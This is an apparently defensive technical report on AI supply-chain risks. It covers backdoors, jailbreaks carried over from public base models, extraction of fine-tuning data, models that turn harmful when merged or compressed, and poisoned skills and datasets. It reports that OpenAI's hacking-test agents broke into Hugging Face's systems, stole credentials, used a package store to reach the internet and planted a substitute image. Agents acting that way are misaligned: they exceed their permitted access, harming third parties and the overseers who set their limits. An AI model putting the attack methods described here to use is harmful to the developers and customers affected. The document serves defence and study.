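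A defender who uses this method on a downloaded model can check that the known backdoor is gone and that the model still does its job. Neither check measures the success rate of an unknown backdoor, because the defender can't write a prompt that contains its trigger. A model that never had a backdoor would give the same results on both checks.

The defender could estimate the method's reliability by planting test backdoors in copies of the same base and counting how many survive. To show with 95% confidence that the method removes at least 95% of such backdoors, the defender would need 59 tests with no survivors. But the result would apply only to backdoors like those tested, and an attacker could choose a different kind. A company can reasonably use the method to reduce the risk from a base it has already decided to use, but not to justify trusting a base from an unknown source.

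Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. The agent has to issue a command to do any damage, and a defender can block a dangerous command without knowing what triggered it.

### Attacks worked out on a public base

A fine-tuned model can inherit weaknesses that nobody planted, including vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can search for jailbreaks automatically by changing a prompt and watching how the model's internal activations respond. A company can prevent this search on its fine-tuned model by keeping the weights private, but an attacker can still run it on the public base.

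Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how often jailbreaks developed on a public base model also work on a private model fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned eight public chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five ordinary datasets each. They prepared the attacks without querying the fine-tuned models. With their strongest method, between 63% and 89% of 100 harmful requests succeeded on both the base and the fine-tuned models, depending on the base. GCG, an established method, succeeded on 9% to 40%.

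The fine-tuning method made little difference. On models trained on one of the datasets, the strongest attack succeeded 66–85% of the time with LoRA adapters and 57–82% of the time after 4-bit quantization. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points but still left it between 54% and 76%.

Some of this success does not depend on inheritance, since jailbreaks prepared on one base often worked more than 60% of the time on models derived from a different one. Jailbreaks usually worked best when prepared on the matching base, so knowing which base a company used helps an attacker. Keeping the base secret is still weak protection, because many attacks work without this knowledge and outsiders can often identify the base from a model's answers.

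Researchers had already found similar weaknesses in other kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports that inputs which fooled a text classifier on Hugging Face also fooled models fine-tuned from it 79% of the time on average. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that images altered to fool a public vision model also caused errors in models for other tasks, such as captioning.

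Tan and colleagues tested existing defences on models from four of the bases and found that they helped only a little. A filter that rejects unnatural-looking text had no effect. Safety reminders, extra training on refusals and a method that disrupts harmful internal activations left attack success rates between 47% and 86%. The tests did not include a separate model that screens answers before users see them, which a hosted service can add.

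Tan and colleagues' own defence reduced the rates to between 18% and 31%. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the base's weights without changing its outputs. The size of the improvement is surprising because the rearranged copy gives the same answers as the public base, so a prompt that fools the base must also fool the copy. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning. Other researchers should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

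Including the attacker's method in the safety tests is more dependable. The developer can search for jailbreaks on the public base model, try them on the fine-tuned model and count how many still work. A standard set of harmful requests without jailbreaks would miss those that carry over from the base.

### Theft of fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune models on private material, such as customer messages and internal documents. Training on their own computers keeps the files in-house, but the fine-tuned model may memorise parts of them. If the company puts the model online, someone who tampered with the base model may be able to extract the memorised data by prompting the fine-tuned one.

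In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the maker of a base model can extract the questions in a developer's fine-tuning data by altering only the model's weights. Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. After a developer has fine-tuned and deployed the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the developer's questions instead. The attack doesn't recover the answers, but the questions can contain customers' details, and an attacker can recreate the dataset by having another model answer them.

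The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Under realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions in the training examples word for word. When they knew all the questions' opening words, the figure reached 94.9%. The tampering did not lower the models' scores on general tests, so a quality check would not have detected it. Some data can leak even without tampering. In one comparison on a 7B model, they recovered 39.6% of the questions from the tampered version and 9.1% from the normal one.

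The attack depends on training the model to predict the user's question as well as the answer, which makes it memorise both. Many fine-tuning programs can do this, and in several open-source ones it is the default. Computing the loss only on the answers should remove much of the risk, and it usually does little harm to performance because the deployed model only has to write answers.

Other defences worked less well. A developer can test whether a model is suspiciously good at repeating its training data, but an attacker can evade this test by using a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction. Training for more passes over the data can make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model and adds random noise, reduces the leak but often makes the model much less useful.

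Tampering with the code supplied with a model can expose even rarer data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on three training sets in which synthetic secrets, such as passwords and access keys, made up about 0.37% of the tokens. Malicious model code found the secrets during training and made the model memorise them. The researchers then recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly by querying the finished model. A version of the attack that altered only the weights recovered none, because random strings are hard for a model to memorise from ordinary training.

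Disconnecting the training computer from the internet does not stop this attack, because the code never sends anything out. The company itself releases the secrets when it deploys the model. Training also looked fairly normal. It took 13.8% longer, the reported loss stayed close to that of a clean run, and performance on the intended tasks fell by less than 3%.

Reading the code before using it offers limited protection. Four automatic scanners raised no alerts. In 30 reviews by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither model identified the theft, and both described the malicious parts as unusual engineering or data maintenance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who carefully traced how data moved through the code might find it. Differential privacy reduced the recovery rate to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and malicious code could switch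 it off.

Refusing custom model code also prevents this attack, but it rules out many models. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models that Li and colleagues checked on Hugging Face required such code. Companies should also remove passwords, access keys and unnecessary personal details from the data before training. A model can't leak details that were never in its training data, so removing them protects against tampered weights, tampered code and accidental memorisation.

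## Combining adapters, merged models and compressed copies

A developer can test a base model and two adapters separately, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still get a harmful system by combining them. The combined system runs on a different set of weights from any the developer tested, so only a test of the combination shows how it behaves.

### Why parts that pass can fail together

Models' weights can be combined by adding or averaging them, but their behaviour doesn't add up the same way, because each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before it. For example, a two-layer network might multiply its input by a and then by b, and misbehave whenever the result is above 3. Model A has a = 4 and b = 0, while model B has a = 0 and b = 4. Both turn every input into 0, so no test of either model will find a fault. Averaging them gives a = 2 and b = 2, so the merged model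 turns an input of 1 into 4 and misbehaves.

Real networks can fail this way too. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared models whose attack success rates were no better than random guessing before merging and close to 100% afterwards. The attack worked on image models, BERT models and large language models, across 12 datasets. Even the best-informed detectors they tried detected nothing unusual in the models before merging.

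Wang and colleagues built these models to fail when combined, so the result proves that testing parts separately can miss a fault, but it doesn't show how often ordinary parts produce one. The argument would matter much less in practice if the safety scores of ordinary combinations were predictable from the scores of their parts. Someone could check this by predicting the scores of a few hundred randomly chosen public merges from their parents' scores, then comparing the errors with the normal variation between repeated tests. The studies described below are far smaller, and they support different conclusions.

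### Averaging two models

The simplest kind of merging averages the weights of models fine-tuned from the same base. If W₀ is the base's weights, and Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes that fine-tuning made in models A and B, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + αΔ_A + (1 − α)Δ_B

With α = 0.5, the merged model gets half of each change. It does not necessarily get half of each behaviour. Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where the score s rises in proportion to the change in the weights:

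| | Base model | Full change | Half the change | Midpoint of base and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | s = −2, 12% | s = 4, 98% | s = 1, 73% | 55% |
| Obeying a hidden trigger | s = −6, 0.2% | s = 2, 88% | s = −2, 12% | 44% |

Halving the change keeps most of the refusals and removes most of the backdoor, but with other starting numbers it would do the opposite.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a similar imbalance in a real model. They fine-tuned two copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B, one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and the other to refuse jailbreaks, and then averaged the two with equal weights:

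| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Equal average of the two | 12.7% | 81.1% |

The merged model kept nearly all of the refusal behaviour but lost most of the grading ability. Three other merging methods gave much the same result. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this mainly to the size of the weight changes, since refusal training moved the weights of every layer four to five times as far as grading training did. When they retrained the refusing model on far fewer examples, matching the number used for the grading model, the merged model still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Random guessing among the four grades would do better, so the merged model was probably often failing to give a grade at all. The study covers one small model and one pair of skills.

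Chen and colleagues compared eight merged models that people download with their parent models on hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The merged models' risks were usually close to those of their riskiest or safest parent, and rarely near the parents' average. For instance, two of the merged models hallucinated about as little as their better parent, and another about as much as its worse one.

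Eight merges are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and most of them came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Chen and colleagues suggest that the parent closest to a decision boundary dominates the others, but they didn't test this. Their practical warning, that a developer who has measured only one parent knows very little about the merged model, doesn't depend on that explanation.

Other merges have caused no problems. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task-specific models in all ten possible pairs and tested the merged models on harmful requests from AdvBench, the same collection Chen and colleagues used for jailbreaks. Compliance stayed near zero. This is reassuring about merging well-behaved models, but it doesn't show which of the two patterns holds. If both parents almost always refuse, the merged model would score about the same whether it matched their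 average, the better parent or the worse one.

The evidence on backdoors is mixed for a similar reason. *BadJudge* (2025) treats merging as a defence, because a weight of about 0.5 can dilute a backdoor that only one of the models carries. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated the part of an image model's weights that carried a backdoor and added it to a clean model at increasing strength. Attack success rose steeply while ordinary accuracy held. Because the rise was so steep, a diluted backdoor may nearly vanish or keep working, depending on its original strength. Pawlak and colleagues also made backdoors that survived when the poisoned model was one of ten in the average. Merging with a clean model may therefore weaken a backdoor, but it is not a reliable way to remove an undetected one.

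### Adapters from strangers

An adapter file is small compared with its base model, but its correction applies to every input. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) altered seven weight matrices in each of the 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 196 in total. A stranger's adapter can change the model's tone, remove its refusals or add a backdoor, even if the developer chose the base model carefully.

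An adapter can work as advertised when a developer tries it and still contain a backdoor. *LoRATK* describes a backdoor adapter that an attacker trains once and then merges into many useful adapters without further training. The merged adapters keep both the useful skill and the backdoor, so an attacker can produce infected adapters in bulk.

The largest detection test so far is on image generators, where adapters are especially common. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) score every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the adapter reacts to it, much as Khilar did with fine-tuned language models. The trigger and similar words stand out. Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they assumed were clean. It caught 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the clean ones.

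The false-alarm rate depends mostly on the chosen threshold. Liu and Zhang set theirs to flag about a tenth of a reference set of clean adapters. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.2%, but detection fell to 84.3%. Detection also varied by attack type, from 80% for the hardest of the seven to 100% for five of them. The scanner also lists suspicious words for a person to try. A real trigger word, or part of one, was among the top five for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters.

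Nearly all of these tests used one family of image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and attacks with their published default settings. In a trial on other models, one trigger spread its signal over more than 900 neighbouring tokens, and the scanner did poorly until Liu and Zhang changed a setting. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know to change that setting.

The figures for language models look better but come from narrower tests. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarise each adapter's changes to the attention layers in 20 numbers and train a simple classifier on them. It correctly sorted every test adapter for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization* also reports perfect separation on its single model, using only the size of the changes. In both studies the clean and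 poisoned adapters came from the researchers' own test sets. The first study's classifier also learned from labelled examples of poisoned adapters, which TokenScanner doesn't need, so it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

Inspecting weights worked much less well in a third study, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026). A language model read a one-page statistical summary of each adapter's changes and flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. When the same model read a page comparing outputs instead, it flagged 41 of the 48, and only one of 48 clean adapters. The statistical summary was badly suited to these adapters because one of its main tables covered layers they didn't change. Still, a developer who can run the model should compare outputs as well as scan the weights. According to *Token-Level Generalization*, however, comparing outputs works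 only if some of the prompts are close to the unknown trigger.

### What ordinary compression does to refusals

Quantization rounds nearly every weight. For most purposes the effect is small, but it can move a model's refusals in either direction.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their ordinary 4-bit copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, but the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B was less safe in one respect. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it went on to write something harmful 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the full-precision model. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

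To test whether any disturbance of that size would do the same, Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, so the particular pattern of rounding mattered. Kaya then scaled the real rounding errors up and down and reversed them, and compliance changed almost in proportion. This counts against a strong form of the composition argument. For changes as small as rounding, behaviour may be close to linear in the weights, so that halving the change roughly halves the effect. The effect is still not predictable, because none of Kaya's measurements could be used to tell which copies would shift. Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, did not change compliance in either of the two models that had shifted.

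The usual quality checks can also miss changes in how a compressed model responds to jailbreaks. With half the normal rounding error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Kaya recommends 8-bit copies where memory allows, since none of them changed significantly.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found similarly uneven effects in compressed copies of Qwen3-4B. In one 4-bit format, the instruction-following score fell by only one point, while compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. Compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 14.7% to 19.0% in that format but fell to 11.0% in another, AWQ. With 300 prompts per test, the SORRY-Bench changes could be due to chance, but the rise in compliance with deceptive requests is probably real.

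Extreme compression is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested four models at 8, 4 and 2 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly resembled the originals. At 2 bits hallucination generally rose, but jailbreaks and prompt injections often became much *less* successful, especially on the two smallest models. (The paper's introduction says that jailbreak rates tend to rise at 2 bits, which contradicts its own results section.)

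A 2-bit model may resist jailbreaks only because it has become too degraded to carry out the request. Degradation can also raise measured compliance with harmful requests. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its measured compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense. Someone has to read a sample of the answers before treating a rise or fall in measured compliance as a change in safety.

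### Models that turn harmful when compressed

A malicious publisher can also prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly after compression. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this for language models in 2024, using simple rounding methods. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed the same for GGUF files, in tests of three models and nine compression types. The compressed and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting the attacker's content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

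Compressing the model switches the behaviour on, without any trigger phrase. The person who compresses it is often an honest volunteer, who would find nothing wrong with the original even after checking it carefully.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, tested a repair for such models. It runs harmless prompts through the compressed model, compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would have produced, and adds a correction where the two differ most. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B under one of the attacks they tried:

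| Behaviour | Full precision | Compressed | Compressed and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0% | 82.0% | 0% |
| Inserting the attacker's content | 0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 1.1% | 21.1% | 1.1% |

A smaller version of the correction worked nearly as well and needed only about 3% more memory. The defender can apply the repair without knowing what the attack does, but needs the full-precision model, so it can't help someone who has only the compressed file. The repair also makes the compressed model behave like the original, so an ordinary backdoor that already works at full precision would presumably survive.

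Safety tests therefore have to cover the compressed file itself, since even an honest copy can differ from the original by ten points.

### Traits that pass through distillation

Although distillation copies no weights, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that the new model can still learn things a developer wouldn't catch by reading the training data. In their basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats too.

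Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Traits could pass to the student through numbers, computer code or written reasoning, and they included misalignment as well as a preference for cats.

The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher, which belongs to a different model family. The students chose the teacher's favourite animal no more often than a Qwen model without this training did (for cats, 1.2% against 2.0%). Transfer from Qwen to OLMo also failed. According to the paper, the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. The shift would not carry over to a model with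 different internal representations.

Later work has confirmed the effect but made it look less dependable. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the original findings and tested new traits, a chess task and another model. The effect's strength varied considerably across traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other studies that found the effect brittle. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from training with adapters. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

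Unwanted traits can spread this way, but so far they have not done so reliably. The risk matters most to a developer who generates training data with one fine-tuned version of a base model and uses it to train another. Choosing a teacher from a different family is the simplest precaution. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that finds and blocks a transferred trait without prior knowledge of the trait. The paper reports tests only on Qwen2.5-7B with small adapters. The method also relies on the teacher showing the trait consistently across tasks, which a backdoored teacher would not do.

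### Testing a combination

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts that can all work together, there are

- n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs
- 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more

Ten parts make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Testing every pair is often possible, but it can't rule out a fault that appears only when three parts are combined. A developer therefore has to limit what users can combine. Suppose a product has one base and six adapters, runs at most two adapters at once and ships in two levels of compression. The base alone, each single adapter and the 15 pairs make 22 versions, or 44 with both levels of compression. At 440 prompts each, that is 19,360 answers, which a company can afford to generate and score automatically.

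A reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. **Write down the permitted combinations.** Include the merging weights, the strength of each adapter and the compression format. Have the software refuse anything else.
2. **Test every part on the same prompts.** For a merge, that means all the parents. For an adapter, it means the base with and without it.
3. **Build the final files and test those.** Compress last if the product does, because compressing before merging can give different weights.
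4. **Compare the result with the worst part and with a fixed minimum.** The average of the parts is a poor guide to what the combination should score.
5. **Scan the combination for backdoors too.** Wang and colleagues' models would have passed any scan done before merging.
6. **Test an 8-bit copy as a control when judging a 4-bit one.** In Kaya's tests, 8-bit compression changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

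Because of that last finding, a few changed answers prove nothing, and the developer should look at the balance of changes. If b is the number of prompts on which only the original complied, c the number on which only the new version did, and n the total, then

change in compliance = (c − b) ÷ n

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Kaya used 400 prompts for Llama 3.2 3B, with b = 54 and c = 13. Compliance fell by 10.3 points, plus or minus 3.9. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would have given a wider margin of 6.7 points.

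## Securing the software, data and hosting platform around the model

A model needs other software to load it, send it users' messages and act on its answers. Most of that software is ready-made too, and a fault in it can expose passwords and customer data even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights.

### What each part can reach

A developer building a support assistant for an online shop might fine-tune an open-weight model from Hugging Face on a public dataset of support conversations and run it with a serving program such as vLLM. A gateway library could pass difficult questions to larger hosted models. The assistant could also look up orders and issue refunds.

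| Part | Weights | Credentials | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training library | Reads and changes them | Usually a hub token and cloud keys | Any customer messages used for fine-tuning |
| Dataset | Shapes them through its examples | None, unless opening it runs code | Only what it contains |
| Serving software | Reads them | Keys for the systems it connects to | Every message and answer |
| Gateway library | None | A key for each model provider | Every message it passes on |
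| Agent tools and skills | Usually none | The accounts the agent can use | Whatever the agent can read |
| Model hub | Stores the published copy | Users' access tokens | Private models and datasets |

Each part of the system around the model may have more permissions than it needs for its job. A Python package can normally read anything that the program using it can read. A small date-formatting package used by the serving software may therefore have the same access to customers' messages as that software.

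### A compromised package

LiteLLM is a gateway library that gives developers one interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. Both contained a program that stole credentials. Willison (2026) reports in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the program in 1.82.7 ran only when other software loaded the library, but that installing 1.82.8 was enough to expose credentials.

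It is unclear how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say it was about 40 minutes from the first release at 10:39 UTC. The security company Integrity360 says PyPI blocked the downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after that release. The longer estimate fits better with the rest of Integrity360's timeline, in which researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have passed.

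The number of victims is also uncertain. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reports 95 million downloads in the month before the compromise. At that average rate, people and automated systems would download the library about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and 400,000 times in three hours. Both figures probably overstate the harm, partly because many downloads are of older versions.

FutureSearch found the attack partly by luck. A mistake in the malware made it start more and more copies of itself until the researchers' system crashed. Without that mistake, the stealer might have gone unnoticed for much longer. About an hour after the discovery, the attackers flooded the public report with automated comments and used maintainers' accounts to close it.

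LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in their release process. On the same day, Coopersmith's (2026) *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* had already linked the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy. Researchers at Endor Labs and JFrog, cited in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions*, found that the attackers had added the malicious code only to the packages on PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed it.

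METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* explains that customers running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were not affected because the image uses fixed versions of its components. Anyone who had installed a compromised version had to replace every credential the malware could have read, since removing the package doesn't disable a stolen key.

The developers found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists SHA-256 hashes for the versions checked. On 30 March, the developers released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system with isolated environments.

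### Agent tools and skills

An agent tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that looks up an order. A skill is typically a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task requires it. Developers share both through public marketplaces.

A malicious skill can contain a script that steals credentials, as the altered LiteLLM did. It can also do harm without code, by instructing the agent to misuse access it already has. For example, a skill for handling refunds could tell the agent to send each customer's address to an outside website "for verification". A scanner looking for dangerous functions would miss this attack because the instruction is written in ordinary English.

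The agent may not detect the attack either, because its owner's instructions and the skill's instructions both reach it as text, and it is supposed to follow the skill. Some models would probably be easier to exploit than others, as with the hidden instructions that Fogel and colleagues put in chat templates.

One advantage of skills over weights is that people can read them. A developer can read a two-page skill before installing it and then read only the changes in each update. But if the skill fetches instructions from a website while it runs, its author can change those instructions at any time, so it is safer to reject the skill or copy the instructions into it.

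Even a tool from a reputable company can give an agent more access than its owner intended. In its 2026 hacking tests, OpenAI let agents install software through an internal package store but gave them no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used the store to exchange messages and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. A list of an agent's tools is therefore only a rough guide to what the agent can do.

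### Datasets

A dataset can do harm as soon as software opens it, because some datasets include loading code or settings that the software executes. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing servers, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack did not require anyone to train a model on the data. A developer who opens an unknown dataset on a laptop that holds cloud keys takes a similar risk, so datasets need the same isolation as model files.

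Poisoned examples take longer to do damage and are harder to notice. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a small contribution to a large public dataset might be enough to poison a model. No one can read a pretraining dataset of trillions of tokens, but a fine-tuning dataset is often small enough to check. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 examples take about 42 hours to read. A reader would probably notice gibberish after a strange phrase but would probably miss a subtle security flaw in working code. When the dataset changes, the reader can compare it with the checked version and read only the new rows.

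Datasets can also expose their contributors. During the July break-in, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could make changes on the site. An attacker with such a credential could upload a new version of a model under its real maker's name.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents took part.

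The agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. By OpenAI's account, they:

- ran their own code on 41 production servers that process datasets
- gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network, code repositories and staff messaging
- downloaded four private code repositories

The known effect on customers was much smaller. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently connected with the hacking tests. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

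Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications). It also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. But Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package doesn't prove that nobody had write access. The agents did change one private source code repository, though the change never reached a release. They also used public dataset repositories to store stolen material, including an encrypted private archive.

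The evidence that published models are intact comes mainly from Hugging Face and OpenAI, both of which worked with outside security specialists. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the METR and Redwood researchers did not examine the extent of the compromise because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. A developer who recorded a model's SHA-256 hashes before July can check that model without relying on either company.

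Hugging Face discovered the break-in with its own automated monitoring. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, about a week after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Its disclosure did not ask them to download their models again. The company gave similar advice in 2024, when it suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored in Spaces. It also recommended then that users switch to fine-grained tokens, which give access only to chosen resources (Dataconomy, 2024).

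### Which ordinary defences still work

The LiteLLM compromise was an ordinary software supply-chain attack that happened to hit an AI library. A week later, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used developer tool. Neither attack required any knowledge of machine learning. OpenAI was among the companies exposed by the Axios attack, but it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software, according to NE Herald.

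Four established defences work for AI systems too, though they protect weights less completely than code:

| Defence | What it does for packages and tools | What it does for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions, checked by hash | Blocks a malicious update | Blocks a substituted file, but keeps any backdoor already in the chosen version |
| Isolated builds | Limits what hostile code can reach | Limits code that runs during loading or training, but not what the model learns |
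| Minimal credentials | Limits what a thief can use | Limits the damage a misbehaving agent can do |
| Local copies | Keeps the product working if a package disappears | Does the same for a model, including its faults |

Local copies need their own protection. In July one of OpenAI's agents placed a substitute software image in the company's internal package store under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems had run it. A system that requested the image by name could have received the substitute. Requesting it by hash would have prevented this, because the substitute would have been rejected.

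The defences that depend on reading or rebuilding the product don't carry over to model weights. Researchers could tell that LiteLLM's packages contained code missing from its public source, but an open-weight model usually has no equivalent source to compare with. Even if a developer has the previous version, legitimate fine-tuning may change millions of weights with no readable explanation of the changes.

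A pretrained model is harder to rebuild than ordinary software. LiteLLM's developers released a clean version six days after the attack because they still had trustworthy source code. A company that distrusts its base model would have to repeat the pretraining, which it usually can't do. It could test the model's behaviour instead, but that can't prove the model is clean.

### Where a small team should start

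A team of three or four people can't introduce every defence at once, so it makes sense to start with measures that limit the damage from any attack, then add easy ways to prevent common attacks, and leave time-consuming checks with uncertain results until last.

1. Reduce what each credential can do. Give each service its own key with a spending limit, use read-only hub tokens wherever possible, and keep production keys off training machines. This comes first because it still helps after every other defence has failed, and it makes stolen keys quicker to replace.
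2. Fix the version and hash of every package, model and dataset, and wait several days before installing routine updates. This costs almost nothing and would have kept both bad LiteLLM versions out. Security fixes shouldn't wait, as the flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library showed.
3. Install few agent skills, read each one in full, and require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Approval limits the harm even when someone has missed a malicious instruction.
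4. Keep tested copies of the model, data and packages in storage the team controls. This protects the product if the hub suffers another break-in, a publisher deletes a repository or a new owner such as Nvidia changes the terms. It ranks below fixed versions because a copy is only useful if the team knows exactly what it copied.
5. Install packages and train models on an isolated machine with restricted outgoing traffic. This stops many thefts that the earlier steps miss, but it takes more work to set up and maintain. It also can't stop code that hides secrets in the weights, as Li and colleagues' attack did.
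6. Scan the weights for backdoors. This is worth doing for a model from an unfamiliar publisher, but a small team will struggle to interpret the result, and choosing a better-known publisher may cost less.

A team whose agent can already spend money or delete records should do the third step first. Such an agent can cause a loss without anyone stealing a credential, and adding an approval step may take only an afternoon.

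## Keeping records, replacing a faulty component and deciding who is responsible

When someone finds a fault in a published model, every company that built on the model has to work out whether its own systems contain the fault. A company that keeps an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's parts, can search that file instead of depending on what its engineers remember.

### What a record contains

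Suppose an online shop fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its support conversations. A short entry for the result might look like this (the names, scores and shortened hashes are invented):

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finished model | Llama-Shop-Support 1.4, SHA-256 c41e…70b2 |
| Base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the account meta-llama, commit 7d20…e5f8, SHA-256 of each weight file |
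| Adapter | LoRA, rank 16, SHA-256 93ab…1d6c |
| Dataset | 20,000 support conversations, 10 million tokens, customers' details removed, SHA-256 08f7…b3e9 |
| Training | One pass of supervised fine-tuning, at most 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, settings file attached |
| Software | transformers 5.3.0, plus 142 other packages with their versions and hashes |
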